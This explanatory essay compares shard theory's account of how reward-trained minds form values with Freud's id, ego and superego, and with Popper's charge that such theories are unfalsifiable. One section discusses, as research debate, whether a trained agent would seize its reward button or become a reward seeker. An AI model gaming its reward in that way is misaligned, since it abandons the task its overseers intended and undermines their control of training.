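# Freud's id, ego and superego, the charge of unfalsifiability, and what they imply for shard theory

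## What is shard theory, and why compare it with Freud?

Shard theory is an account of how minds that learn by reward acquire values. Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student in computer science at Oregon State University, and Alex Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, proposed it in 2022. They hold that people and neural networks trained by reward have many learned influences on their decisions, which they call shards, rather than a single overriding goal. Each shard is active only in situations similar to those in which reward strengthened it.

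Sigmund Freud, the founder of psychoanalysis, also explained behavior by conflict inside the mind. In 1923 he divided the mind into an id, an ego and a superego. The philosopher Karl Popper and others complained that Freud's theory could explain anything a person might do, so no behavior could show it to be wrong. Shard theory also posits inner parts that pull in different directions, so the complaint may apply to it too. Judging whether it does requires some knowledge of how learning from reward works, because most of shard theory's claims are about that process.

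### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning trains a system, called an agent, by scoring what it does. The agent takes an action in some situation, receives a number (the reward) and moves on to a new situation. Nobody tells it what the right action would have been. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence in Intelligent Tutoring* (2026) writes the agent's behavior as a policy, $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, which is the probability of taking action $a$ in situation $s$. Here $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers inside the agent. If those numbers are the weights of a neural network, the agent is a policy network. For example, a policy network might take a picture of a maze as input and output a probability for each direction the agent could move.

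Training usually aims at the weights that bring in the most reward on average,

$$\max_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}[R(\tau)],$$

where $\tau$ is one whole run of situations and actions and $R(\tau)$ is the total reward along it.

The trouble is that reward often comes late. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, begins with AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go professional Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016. A game of Go can run to well over a hundred moves, and a win at the end reveals nothing directly about which of them were any good. Credit assignment is the process that determines which earlier choices, and which computations behind them, a reward strengthens. One of the simplest methods, REINFORCE, does it like this:

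$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \, R(\tau) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

For every action the agent took, the gradient term gives the direction to nudge the weights to make that action more probable in the same situation. The method adds up these nudges and scales them by the total reward and a small step size $\alpha$. This is crude, since it strengthens the blunders in a won game along with the good moves. But good moves occur more often in wins than in losses, and the difference accumulates over enough games.

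The reward in that formula multiplies a change to the weights. The rule does not require the network to receive the reward as an input or to represent it, let alone to want it.

### The baby and the juice

Pope, Turner, Charles Foster and Logan Smith developed the idea in *Shard Theory*, a series of forum posts that began in July 2022. Pope and Turner published the central post in September. Its running example is a baby who likes juice.

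A baby's brain innately responds to the taste of sugar with reward. At first the baby gets juice more or less by luck, when it moves an arm and a pouch is within reach. In this first reinforcement event, the reward strengthens whatever computations ran just before, which might be no more than "pouch in front of me, so reach". The next time the baby sees a pouch, it is a little more likely to reach for it, which leads to more juice and more strengthening. *Shard theory is it true for humans*, an essay that checks the theory against psychology and neuroscience, describes the baby then learning that it also helps to move around to find the pouch and to model where it might be.

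Together these computations make up a juice-shard. A shard is a learned computation, or a set of them, that influences decisions in situations like those in which reward reinforced it. The juice-shard has little or no effect when the baby neither sees juice nor thinks of it. It steers the baby toward juice rather than toward reward itself, because the baby was dealing with pouches when reward strengthened the computations and did not know that a reward system existed.

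The same account is meant to explain values less tied to the body. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a summary from CHAI, Turner's institute at the time, gives the example of a friend's smile triggering reward. Credit assignment then strengthens the thoughts that led to the reward, such as deciding to spend time with the friend or telling a joke. This produces a "friendship-shard" that activates when the friend is nearby.

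A person usually has several shards active at once but can carry out only one plan. Pope and Turner describe the choice between plans as bidding. The juice-shard pushes for plans that the baby expects to lead to juice, and may push against plans that don't. It is less clear how literally to take this. Pope and Turner have denied that shards are little agents, each with its own model of the world, and have estimated that most shards optimize only in the sense that a bacterium or a thermostat does. LessWrong's *Shard Theory*, a wiki entry on the forum where much of the discussion took place, allows for shards sophisticated enough to be modeled as negotiating with each other, and suggests that this might explain akrasia, the habit of acting against one's own better judgment. The two descriptions are somewhat in tension, and the more the shards resemble people, the closer the theory comes to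 the kind of inner drama that people associate with Freud.

### Three assumptions about the brain

The juice story is true of people only if the brain works as Pope and Turner assumed. Pope went through their three assumptions in an interview with Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP (2023).

- **The cortex starts largely untrained.** Genes lay down its overall architecture, but most of its circuits begin in a more or less random state and acquire their function through learning.
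- **The brain does self-supervised learning.** It constantly predicts what its senses will report next and corrects itself by what they do report. Language models learn in much the same way when they predict the next piece of a text. In the baby, this is what supplies a concept of a juice pouch for a shard to make use of.
- **The brain does reinforcement learning.** Simple, genetically specified circuits give out reward for things like sugar, and the reward strengthens the computations that came before it.

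Pope qualified this account in the interview. The genome does specify some behavior outright, such as the heartbeat and probably the flinch from pain, and infants seem to have an inborn tendency to look at faces. Things that reliably precede a reward can also become rewarding themselves, such as the sound a dog trainer always makes before giving a treat. Pope also rejected the label "blank slate". When Filan raised the case of twins who grow up apart but turn out alike, Pope answered that for almost any trait the starting guess should be half genes and half environment. He differs from more nativist views in holding that genes mostly shape values indirectly, by setting what counts as rewarding. For example, a person with a strong response to sugar ends up fond of ice cream without having a gene for liking ice cream.

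One experiment that Pope described is harder to fit into the simple picture. Researchers sprayed very salty water into rats' mouths, and the rats, which hated it, learned to avoid the sprayer. When the researchers then injected a compound that mimics severe salt deprivation, the rats went straight to the sprayer, even though every experience they had had with it was unpleasant. Past reinforcement alone would predict that they would keep avoiding it. Pope proposed that the genome wires in a predictor of salty tastes, that this predictor learns over the rat's lifetime which things are salty, and that another inborn rule makes those things attractive when the body runs short of salt. This is plausible, and there are good evolutionary reasons for an animal to have such a mechanism. But it also gives the genome a way to redirect behavior that the baby's story didn't include, and the more such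 mechanisms the theory allows, the harder it becomes to say what the three assumptions rule out.

*Shard theory is it true for humans* objects that the juice story captures conditioning quite well but leaves out top-down influences, such as conscious planning and the large share of our ideas that come from what other people tell us. Pope would presumably reply that a shard can respond to thoughts as well as to sights. In the interview he said that a person's own train of thought can set off a shard, and that the shard can influence what the person decides to think next.

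### What the theory opposes

In the July 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, argued that training by reward does not, in general, produce "reward optimizers". The essay defines a reward optimizer as an agent that would reliably choose getting the reward without eating pizza over eating pizza without getting the reward. Turner was arguing against an easy reading of a standard definition of reinforcement learning, which describes it as learning to maximize a numerical reward signal. On that reading, the definition states what the trained agent wants.

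Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. The robot's computations at those moments are presumably about trash, so those computations get strengthened. Later the robot works out that pressing the button changes how it thinks. It still has no apparent reason to seize the button, because nothing in its history has strengthened button-seizing, and if it became devoted to the button it would leave trash lying around, which is bad by its current values. Turner compares reward to a chisel that shapes the agent, and the agent's values are whatever results from that shaping.

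The argument depends on what the agent was computing when it received the reward. Turner granted that if it had been thinking "this will be so rewarding", the reward would strengthen that thought too, and the agent would drift toward caring about reward. His 2022 argument assumed that agents have no such thoughts early in training. That assumption fits language models poorly, because they are trained on a great deal of text about reward before any reinforcement learning begins. Turner conceded this in a later essay and now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce it spontaneously. Not everyone accepted the original argument. In *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum user asks for proofs or experiments that would settle the matter, and notes that the pseudonymous writer gwern had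 argued that reward is the optimization target for a broad range of algorithms.

Shard theory also opposes the more general utility-theoretic account, which describes an agent as maximizing one fixed objective in all situations. That objective could be reward, money, or a complicated weighting of everything the agent cares about. On AXRP, Pope gave the counterexample of a person who hides the Oreos. Someone with a fixed value for cookies and a fixed value for fitness would weigh the two and either eat the cookie or leave it, and would gain nothing by putting it out of sight. Under shard theory, hiding it makes sense because the shards that are active while someone reflects on health lead that person to avoid seeing an Oreo later, which would activate a rival shard.

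I think a defender of the fixed objective could get around this by adding a term for the discomfort of resisting temptation, which would make hiding the cookies optimal again.

Pope objects that moves like that one are too easy to make. He told Filan that anything, even a rock or a brick, can be viewed as maximizing some utility function, so you learn almost nothing about what a system will do from knowing that it maximizes one.

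### The comparison with Freud

That objection can also be raised against shard theory. If the person leaves the hidden Oreos alone, a shard theorist can say that the fitness shard outbid the cookie shard, and if the person digs them out at midnight, that the cookie shard won. EBSCO's *Freud's Structural Model of the Psyche* describes an id that seeks immediate gratification, a superego that holds the person to moral standards, and an ego that mediates between them. A Freudian can therefore say that the superego got its way in the first case and the id in the second. Both theories explain conduct by competition among parts of a mind, and such a theory may be able to name a winning part whatever happens, unless its users say beforehand which part should be stronger and when.

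Freud's theory gives everyone the same three parts, while in shard theory people learn many shards, and which ones they have depends on their history. A child who has never tasted juice, for example, has no juice-shard. Each shard is therefore tied to what brought the person reward and in what situations, which one could in principle check. Most of that record is lost for a human being, but engineers who train an artificial network can keep all of it. They can also look inside the network, although they don't yet have a precise definition of a shard to guide the search.

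There is also no sign that Pope and Turner took the idea from Freud. They drew on reinforcement learning and on the work of Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who writes about the brain's motivation systems. *Shard theory is it true for humans* compares the theory with the psychology of conditioning, as seen in Ivan Pavlov's dogs, which learned to salivate at the sound of a metronome, and B. F. Skinner's rats, whose behavior changed with the timing and amount of reward and punishment.

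## How does Freud's model explain behavior?

Freud was in his sixties when he divided the mind into id, ego and superego. For more than twenty years before that, he had sorted mental processes mainly by whether the person was aware of them. He set out the new division, which psychoanalysts call the structural model, in *The Ego and the Id* (1923). He explained it again in a lecture, *The Anatomy of the Mental Personality* (1933), and in *An Outline of Psycho-Analysis* (1940), a summary he wrote in 1938 that was published after his death.

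All three share the same basic picture, in which people have inherited drives that push for satisfaction, live in a world that often doesn't provide it, and carry prohibitions taken over from their parents. Freud explained what people do, including their dreams and illnesses, as the outcome of conflict among the drives, the outside world and the prohibitions.

### Why Freud gave up the older division

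In Freud's older scheme, a thought could be conscious, preconscious or unconscious. A preconscious thought is one a person isn't having now but could easily recall, such as a phone number. An unconscious thought, in the strict sense, is one that some force keeps out of awareness. Freud called this repression and held that the ego carried it out. He also took the ego to be roughly the conscious and preconscious part of the mind, so he saw a neurosis as a conflict between the ego and the unconscious.

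Freud ran into a problem when he asked patients in treatment to say whatever came into their heads. They ran out of associations as they got close to the repressed material, and when he told them that a resistance was at work, they knew nothing about it. In *The Ego and the Id* Freud reasoned that the resistance must come from the ego, so part of the ego had to be unconscious too. That part couldn't be merely preconscious, because it took a lot of work to make patients aware of the resistance.

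Freud also believed that some patients had guilt they didn't feel. These people got worse when he praised them or told them that the treatment was going well. He first took this for defiance, but later concluded that being ill satisfied a need for punishment. He noted that the patients themselves held to the more obvious explanation that analysis was the wrong treatment for them. His observation doesn't rule that out, since patients may also get worse because the treatment is failing, and may find it discouraging to hear about progress. But if Freud was right, a person's conscience could be as unconscious as a forbidden wish.

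Awareness therefore no longer separated the two sides of the conflict. Freud kept "conscious" and "unconscious" as descriptions of mental states and divided the mind by origin and function instead. The three degrees of awareness and the three regions of the mind don't correspond one to one. In the 1933 lecture, Freud guessed that this would dissatisfy his audience, and replied that nobody had a right to expect such a neat arrangement.

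### The id, the ego and the superego

Freud's own terms were the ordinary German *das Es*, *das Ich* and *das Über-Ich*, which mean "the it", "the I" and "the over-I". He wrote about all three as if they were people with aims and fears, and it is hard to explain his theory without doing the same.

The id is the oldest part. It contains everything a person inherits, above all the drives, which are the body's needs as they show up in the mind. By the end of his life Freud recognized two basic drives: Eros, which covers both sexuality and self-preservation, and a drive toward destruction. The id follows the pleasure principle, so it seeks immediate relief from the tension a need creates, regardless of danger or disapproval. It can hold contradictory wishes, and old wishes do not fade with time. All of it is unconscious. Freud admitted in the lecture that he could mostly say only what the id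 is not, and that he had inferred the rest from dreams and neurotic symptoms.

The ego develops from the id as perception and contact with the outside world modify part of it. It controls voluntary movement, stores experience, checks whether something is real or imagined, and puts thought between a wish and an act. Its task is self-preservation. It works by the reality principle, under which a person puts off satisfaction until it is safe. Some of the ego is conscious, much of it is preconscious, and some, including the resistances Freud encountered in treatment, is unconscious.

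Freud thought the ego was weak despite its abilities, because it has to borrow its energy from the id. He compared it to a rider who must hold back a stronger horse. To stay on, the rider often has to steer the horse where it already wants to go.

The superego develops last. In Freud's account, a small boy wants his mother for himself and sees his father as a rival, which Freud named the Oedipus complex. The boy can't win and fears punishment, so he gives up the wish and identifies with his father, whose prohibitions become his own. (In 1923 Freud thought that girls develop in a precisely analogous way, but he dropped this claim within a few years.) Teachers and other authorities add to the superego later. It measures the ego against an ideal and punishes any shortfall with guilt, and its main function is to limit satisfaction. Freud gave it no principle to match the id's pleasure principle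 and the ego's reality principle. Much of it is unconscious, and he placed it further from consciousness than the ego.

In *The Ego and the Id*, Freud held that the superego is stricter the stronger the Oedipus complex was and the faster the child repressed it, so its strictness does not depend only on how strict the parents were. He also held that the superego takes up the aggression a person holds back from others and directs it at the ego, so people who restrain themselves more develop harsher consciences. The ordinary view is that a harsh conscience causes the restraint. Under both views, restrained people should have strict consciences, so an observer would need to find out which came first to tell the views apart.

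The superego can also produce the conduct it forbids. Freud thought that many criminals, especially young ones, felt strong guilt before they committed any crime. On this view, they broke the law because attaching the guilt to something definite was a relief, so a strong superego could lead someone either to obey the law or to break it.

### From a drive to a symptom

*An Outline of Psycho-Analysis* starts with the simplest case, where an action is as it should be because it satisfies the id, the superego and reality all at once. For example, a hungry person with food in the house eats, which needs no further explanation.

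The longer explanation begins when a drive presses for something the superego forbids. Acting on the wish would bring guilt, and the ego registers this in advance as anxiety. (In 1923 Freud still described anxiety as energy that the ego withdraws from a threatening idea and gives off. He revised the theory in 1926, and in the *Outline* anxiety is a warning signal.) The anxiety sets off a defense mechanism, a way the ego keeps an unacceptable wish from awareness or action.

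The wish persists despite the defense. Freud had already argued in his 1894 paper *The defence neuro-psychoses* that the ego cannot treat an unbearable idea as if it had never occurred, because the memory and the feeling attached to it are permanent. The ego therefore has to keep using energy to hold the wish back, while the wish keeps pressing for an outlet. The result is usually a compromise that partly satisfies the wish in a form disguised enough to get past the defense.

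Freud's clearest examples of compromise are dreams. In one, a man who desires a friend's wife dreams of having sex with another woman, who means nothing to him but has the same name as the wife. The dream partly satisfies his desire, and the substitution of another woman makes it acceptable. In another, a man due at work in a hospital keeps sleeping and dreams that he is already there as a patient, so he doesn't need to get up.

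Freud explained neurotic symptoms in the same way. He wrote in the *Outline* that they are either substitutes for some sexual satisfaction or measures to prevent it, and usually a compromise between the two. He could therefore explain both symptoms that look like indulgence and symptoms that look like self-denial, but he couldn't tell from a symptom's appearance alone which wish was behind it. To identify the wish, he relied on the patient's associations, dreams and slips of the tongue, and on what he could reconstruct of the patient's childhood.

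### Five defenses

Repression is the basic defense. The person stops being aware of the wish and resists whenever something threatens to bring it back. Freud thought repression was especially typical of hysteria, an old diagnosis for bodily symptoms without a bodily cause, and that hysterics could repress their guilt as well as their wishes. He regarded repression as proven, and the theory as "irrefutable", because analysts had found a way to remove the force that kept ideas unconscious and make those ideas conscious.

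In reaction formation, the ego develops an attitude opposite to the wish. Freud connected it with obsessional neurosis, in which people torment themselves with scruples and precautions. He believed these came from an impulse to harm someone they loved.

Projection means attributing one's own wish or feeling to somebody else. Freud used it to explain delusions of persecution. In his account, a man who cannot accept his strong attraction to another man turns it into hatred, then experiences the hatred as coming from the other man, who now seems to be persecuting him.

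In displacement, the impulse stays the same but the target changes. The *Outline* gives the example of a non-commissioned officer who takes a reprimand in silence and then vents his anger on the first private he meets. In *The Ego and the Id*, Freud refers to a joke about a village whose only blacksmith has committed a capital crime. The village hangs one of its three tailors instead, because it can't do without a blacksmith.

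Sublimation redirects a drive's energy toward an aim that the person and society can approve of, such as art or intellectual work. Freud applied the idea mainly to sexual energy, and he suggested that this energy might also power ordinary thinking. Later analysts extended the idea to aggression.

### Anger at a father

Suppose a father makes fun of his grown son's job at a family dinner, and this would make the son furious. The son's superego, which he formed largely by identifying with his father, forbids him to attack his father. The model allows at least these outcomes.

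| What happens to the anger | What the family may see |
|---|---|
| No defense acts, or the defense fails | The son shouts at his father |
| Repression | He seems unbothered, but gets a headache or forgets his father's birthday |
| Reaction formation | He is extravagantly kind to his father and insists on paying the bill |
| Projection | He becomes convinced that his father, or his boss, hates him |
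| Displacement | He is openly hostile to the waiter |
| Sublimation | He goes back to work and puts in longer hours than ever |
| Turning the anger on himself | He spends the week feeling worthless |

The last row is based on Freud's remark that people in a rage sometimes tear their own hair or hit their own faces when they would rather hit someone else.

Each row makes sense once we know what the son did. A Freudian who hears that he paid the bill can explain it by reaction formation, and one who hears that he shouted can explain it by the failure of a defense. But he may have paid because he is fond of his father and wasn't angry at all. Freud did not think an analyst could infer hidden anger from a single act. He would have looked for signs that the kindness was exaggerated or compulsive, and would have wanted to hear the son's dreams and associations before deciding. But this extra material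 also needs interpreting, and the interpreter usually already has the theory in mind.

Before the dinner, the model gives only a little guidance about which row to expect. Freud tied particular defenses to particular disorders, so if the son has an obsessional neurosis, reaction formation is a better guess than projection. This would be a real prediction as long as the diagnosis wasn't based on seeing him behave that way. If he has no diagnosis, the outcome depends on how strong the various forces are.

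### The strengths that Freud could not measure

Freud wrote no equation for this, but a crude one shows the difficulty. Let $A$ be the strength of the son's anger and $P$ the combined strength of everything that opposes it. He shouts if $A > P$ and holds back if $A < P$. As with the hidden Oreos, either outcome fits the rule unless someone can estimate $A$ and $P$ without relying on whether he shouts. Without such an estimate, both are free parameters, quantities that a theory's users can set after the fact to fit what they observed. To predict the rest of the table, one would also need to know the strength of each defense.

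Freud knew that the theory depended on quantities. In the 1894 paper he assumed that mental life involves something that can increase, diminish, move and discharge, but added that "we have no means of measuring it" (quoted by EPHEP, a school of psychopathology in Paris). More than forty years later, in the *Outline*, he assumed that some kind of energy is at work in the mind and admitted that he still had no basis for comparing it with other forms of energy.

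Freud did have one rough gauge of resistance. The more effort an analyst needed to make something conscious, the stronger Freud took the resistance against it to be. But the analyst both makes the effort and judges how large it was, and can only do so once the treatment is under way. Freud also wrote that whether a treatment succeeds depends on whether the energy the analyst can mobilize in the patient exceeds the energy working against the analyst. He added that analysts don't always succeed but can usually recognize why they haven't, which is a claim only about explaining the outcome after the event.

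Freud's account of this energy was also unsettled. To explain how love can turn into hate without one drive becoming the other, he assumed in *The Ego and the Id* a neutral energy that can be added to either drive. He wrote that he couldn't get any further without this assumption, but had "no proof to offer". James Strachey, his English editor, found that Freud placed the mind's store of libido, the energy of Eros, in the ego in 1914, in the id in 1923 and in the ego again in 1938. Strachey thought Freud's belief that the id and the ego begin as one could partly reconcile these statements, but concluded that Freud had held different views at different times about how libido first reaches other people.

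In the *Outline*, Freud made the critics' complaint himself. He asked why some people become neurotic when others with much the same dispositions and experiences do not, and answered that the difference is one of quantity. For example, a drive may be too strong, or the demands of life too great for a particular person. He then objected that this answer "explains too much", because it would cover every kind of mental suffering. To make it more specific, he proposed that neuroses begin before about the age of six and that the drives responsible are sexual. This narrows the theory, although he weakened this restriction a little by adding that the childhood neurosis may be so brief that people overlook it, and that neuroses brought on by fright or accidents might be an exception.

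### The Project of 1895

Freud had once tried to specify what the quantity was. In 1895, still close to his training as a neurologist, he drafted what his editors later titled the *Project for a Scientific Psychology*. He said he wanted to make psychology a natural science by representing mental processes as definite quantities in identifiable particles of matter. The particles were neurons, and the quantity was something that flowed through them.

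The draft has three kinds of neuron. The first kind passes on excitation from the outside world without being changed by it. The second kind resists excitation at the points where neurons meet, but each passage lowers the resistance there, making the same path easier to take again. This was Freud's explanation of memory. The third kind produces conscious qualities, such as color. The whole system tends to get rid of the excitation that builds up in it, a tendency that reappears in the later theory as the pleasure principle.

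Freud described even the ego as a group of neurons. He supposed that some neurons of the second kind hold a constant charge, which lets them draw off part of a current flowing toward a painful memory, so the current doesn't revive the memory at full strength. Whether or not the physiology is right, this account explains defense without requiring any part of the mind to be afraid.

No Subject's *A Project for a Scientific Psychology*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of psychoanalysis, describes how quickly Freud drafted the Project. He had the idea in late March and discussed it in September with his friend Wilhelm Fliess, a Berlin physician. He began writing on the train home and had two notebooks ready to send Fliess by October 8. He held back a third, on repression, because he could not get it to work. By November 29, he had told Fliess that he no longer understood the state of mind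 in which he had devised the scheme. It was first published in 1950, eleven years after his death.

In 1895 the Project was not much easier to test than the later theory, because nobody could measure Freud's quantity in a living neuron and he had largely invented his three kinds of neuron to suit the psychology. But he had specified where the quantity was and what it changed as it flowed, and physiologists could eventually have compared that with real nerve cells. When he gave up the scheme, he kept much of its vocabulary. The structural model still has energy that builds up, moves and discharges, but the energy no longer belongs to anything an experimenter could examine. Freud seems to have regarded this as temporary. In the *Outline* he wrote that chemical substances might one day act directly on the amounts of energy in the mind, and that for the moment psychoanalysts had nothing better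 than their technique.

### Are the agencies little persons?

After Freud dropped neurons from his model, he explained the ego's behavior largely by comparing it to people. *The Ego and the Id* compares it to a constitutional monarch who hesitates to use his veto, a slave courting his master's love, and a politician who sees the truth but wants to stay popular. In the 1933 lecture, Freud described the ego as serving three harsh masters and remarked that one cannot regret having personified it when one watches it try to obey them all. Popper compared the id, ego and superego to the gods in Homer.

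The objection is that this explains a person in terms of smaller persons. If the son keeps quiet because his ego is afraid of his superego, someone still has to explain why the ego is afraid, how it knows what the superego will punish, and how it picks a defense. These are the questions people had about the son in the first place. Roy Schafer, an American psychoanalyst, developed this criticism in *A New Language for Psychoanalysis* (1976). He proposed that analysts stop talking about agencies and forces and describe what the whole person does. An analyst would report that the son is angry and avoids admitting it to himself, rather than that his ego has repressed his anger. Schafer still wanted to keep most of what Freud had observed.

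Defenders of the model reply that id, ego and superego are names for groups of functions. The analysts Heinz Hartmann, Ernst Kris and Rudolph Loewenstein defined them this way in the 1940s. On this reading, "the ego" is shorthand for functions such as perceiving, remembering, controlling movement and delaying action, which group together because they serve similar ends and tend to conflict with the drives. Freud's own writing gives this reading some support. In 1923 he introduced the ego as an organization of mental processes, and in the 1933 lecture he warned against imagining sharp borders between the three regions, comparing them instead to areas of color that shade into one another in a modern painting.

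The reply works when the functions are simpler than the person they are supposed to explain. A smoke alarm responds to danger without understanding fire, and a mind could likewise have a process that detects and blocks certain thoughts without knowing why they are forbidden. Pope and Turner rely on the same idea when they compare most shards to a bacterium or a thermostat. The reply works less well for some of the ego's functions, since inventing a respectable reason for a wish, or disguising the wish so that the superego will not recognize it, seems to take most of the intelligence of a whole person. Defining the agencies by their functions also doesn't specify how strong they are, so we still can't predict whether the son's restraint will be stronger than his anger at a given dinner.

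## What did Popper object to?

Karl Popper, an Austrian-born philosopher of science, gave his complaint about Freud in a 1953 lecture at Cambridge, which became the first chapter of his book *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963). Popper (1957), in *Science: Conjectures and Refutations*, recalled being puzzled as a student that Freud's supporters seemed to have so much evidence for his theory, and that the evidence didn't impress him. He was less bothered by Freud's failure to measure anything. He didn't mind if a theory was less exact than physics, and he wasn't asking whether Freud's theory was true.

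### Vienna in 1919

Popper turned seventeen in the summer of 1919. The Austrian Empire had collapsed, there had been a revolution, and students in Vienna were arguing about new theories. Popper was most interested in four: Einstein's theory of relativity, Marx's theory of history, Freud's psychoanalysis, and the "individual psychology" of Alfred Adler, a Viennese doctor who had broken with Freud in 1911. Adler held that people feel inferior in some respect and spend much of their lives trying to make up for it.

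Popper's friends admired Marx, Freud and Adler for how much their theories could explain. A Marxist could find support on every page of a newspaper, including in what the paper left out, and Freud's followers found support in their patients. Both groups could also explain why other people disagreed, since a doubter might be protecting a class interest or suffering from repressions that nobody had analyzed yet.

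Popper helped for a while in the guidance clinics that Adler had set up for children in Vienna's working-class districts. In 1919 he told Adler about a child whose case didn't seem to fit Adler's theory. Adler had never seen the child, but he easily explained the case by inferiority feelings. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler answered, "Because of my thousandfold experience." Popper replied that he supposed this new case had made the experience thousand-and-one-fold.

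We have only Popper's account of this conversation, which he gave more than thirty years later, but the point doesn't depend on Adler's exact words. Adler counted the new case in favor of his theory because he could describe it in the theory's terms. If he had counted the first thousand cases for the same reason, they showed only that he could describe them that way.

### The eclipse

Popper contrasted this with a test of Einstein's theory of gravitation. The theory implies that light bends as it passes a heavy body, so a star whose light passes close to the sun should appear shifted slightly away from the sun. The sun is normally too bright for such a star to be visible, but astronomers can photograph the stars around it during a total eclipse. They can then compare the distances in that photograph with those in a photograph of the same stars taken at night in another season. The British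 astronomer Arthur Eddington organized expeditions to do this in May 1919, and the results agreed with Einstein's prediction.

Popper was impressed by how risky the prediction was. If the stars had not appeared to move, the theory would have been wrong, and he thought everyone before Einstein would have expected a result that contradicted it. He admitted in a footnote that this was slightly too simple, because older physics gives about half of Einstein's shift if light consists of particles. The astronomers therefore had to measure the shift as well as detect it, which made the test harder to pass.

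Over the following winter Popper concluded that a scientific theory has to be falsifiable, meaning that it rules out some possible observation. A falsifiable theory need not be false, and Einstein's passed its test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that any general law can be restated as a prohibition. The conservation of energy, for example, can be restated as "there are no perpetual motion machines". A single working machine would refute the law, but no number of failed attempts to build one could prove it.

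Popper concluded that supporters of almost any theory can find confirmations if they look for them, so a confirmation should count only when it comes from a risky prediction, one that people who didn't know the theory would have expected to fail. He also thought testability comes in degrees, and that a theory is better the more it forbids.

### The man who drowns a child

Popper imagined two men to show that Freud's and Adler's theories ruled out no behavior. One pushes a child into the water to drown it, and the other sacrifices his life trying to save the child.

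A Freudian can say that the first man suffers from repression, perhaps of some part of his Oedipus complex, and that the second has achieved sublimation. An Adlerian can say that both men feel inferior, and that the first needs to prove that he dares to commit a crime and the second that he dares to attempt the rescue. *The Depth Psychologies*, a short account of these schools, describes the range of responses to inferiority that Adler allowed, from neurotic denial and overcompensation to rising to the challenge. The range is so wide that it is hard to think of an act that would fall outside it.

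Popper's Freudian explanation of the murderer is incomplete, because repression keeps a wish out of awareness but doesn't by itself make anybody drown a child. A Freudian would need to add a step, for example that the man is furious with his father and has displaced his anger onto someone weaker, like Freud's officer who shouts at a private. Such a step is easy to add, which is more or less what Popper objected to.

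It also isn't a fault in a theory that it explains opposite acts by different people. Physics explains why a stone sinks and a cork floats. The difference is that a physicist can weigh and measure the stone and the cork beforehand and say which will sink, while Popper saw nothing in Freud that would let an analyst say beforehand which man would drown the child. He put this more clearly in 1974, in a passage that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* quotes. There he wrote that the two theories don't rule out any act by any given person, no matter what situation the person is in. So we can suppose that there is only one man, with one childhood and one set of drives, standing at the edge of the water. Freud's theory has an explanation ready for whichever thing he does. (A shard theorist could find shards for both acts too.)

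### The point in numbers

A little probability shows why explaining everything is a weakness. Suppose that a situation can turn out in ten ways, and that we compare a theory with an even guess, which gives each outcome a probability of 0.1. By Bayes' rule, what happens changes the odds between the two like this:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{theory})}{P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{even guess})}$$

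If the theory assigns a probability of 0.95 to one outcome and that outcome occurs, the fraction is 0.95/0.1, which favors the theory by 9.5 to 1. The remaining 0.05, split evenly among the other nine outcomes, gives each about 0.0056. If one of those occurs, the result favors the guess by 0.1/0.0056, or about 18 to 1. Someone who began by thinking the theory and the guess equally likely would end up about 90% confident in the theory in the first case and about 5% in the second.

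| The theory's probability for its favored outcome | If that outcome occurs | If another occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Gains 9.5 to 1 | Loses about 18 to 1 |
| 0.30 | Gains 3 to 1 | Loses about 1.3 to 1 |
| 0.10 (all ten equal) | No change | No change |

If a theory allows all ten outcomes equally, no outcome can support or weaken it, however many cases its supporters collect. Adler's thousand cases therefore gave his theory no support if it would have fitted any child equally well. The middle row is closer to Freud's link between obsessional neurosis and reaction formation, which gains a little support when an analyst sees the expected defense and loses a little when the analyst sees another.

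An analyst has to assign the 0.95 before learning the result. Someone who first hears what the man at the water did, and then feels that the theory would have led them to expect it, hasn't made a prediction and may be giving 0.95 to whichever outcome occurred. If they would do that for any of ten mutually exclusive outcomes, the probabilities would add up to 9.5, but they can't add up to more than 1.

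Popper would not have done this calculation, because he denied that evidence can ever make a theory likely to be true. He would have accepted the losses in the table as refutations, or near-refutations, but would not have treated the gains as reasons for belief. The two approaches agree on what matters here, which is that a theory gets no credit for an outcome if it would have fitted every other outcome equally well.

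### Homer's gods

Popper applied the same criticism to the structural model. He wrote that "Freud's epic of the Ego, the Super-ego, and the Id" had no substantially stronger claim to be science than Homer's stories from Olympus. He thought such theories describe some facts, but in the way myths do. In the *Iliad*, a god may guide a spear to its target or turn it aside, so either a hit or a miss can be a god's work. Even a listener who knows all about the gods' characters can't predict who will be killed the next day.

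Caudwell (1938) made the comparison before Popper did. In *Studies in a Dying Culture*, a book of Marxist criticism, he called the ego, the superego and the id "mind-deities" and likened them to the weather gods of Olympus. But he was objecting to the way Freud turned processes in the nervous system into glamorous persons, and he thought the older psychology that Freud helped to destroy was even more mythological. Redefining the agencies as groups of functions, as Hartmann and his colleagues did, would answer Caudwell's objection but not Popper's.

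Popper's verdict was milder than people often remember. He said he did not doubt that much of what Freud and Adler described was of considerable importance, and that it might one day have a place in a testable psychology. He thought nearly all scientific theories had begun as myths, and cited the theory of evolution by trial and error proposed by the ancient Greek philosopher Empedocles. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another of Popper's examples, Copernicus's sun-centered system, which at first made no predictions that could have proved it false and became scientific when later astronomers worked out how to test it.

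When Popper called psychoanalysis unscientific, he meant that psychoanalysts couldn't claim that observations supported their theories in the way that Einstein could. He didn't mean that psychoanalysis was worthless, meaningless, or even false. His objection left open the possibility that somebody would add the missing detail later.

### When defenders rescue a theory

The complaint that Freud's theory forbids nothing is about what the theory says. Popper's chapter also makes two complaints about how people use a theory, which are easy to confuse with the first. When evidence goes against their theory, people may save it with an ad hoc rescue, a change or added assumption that yields no new test. They may also read each case in the light of the theory and then count that reading as evidence for it.

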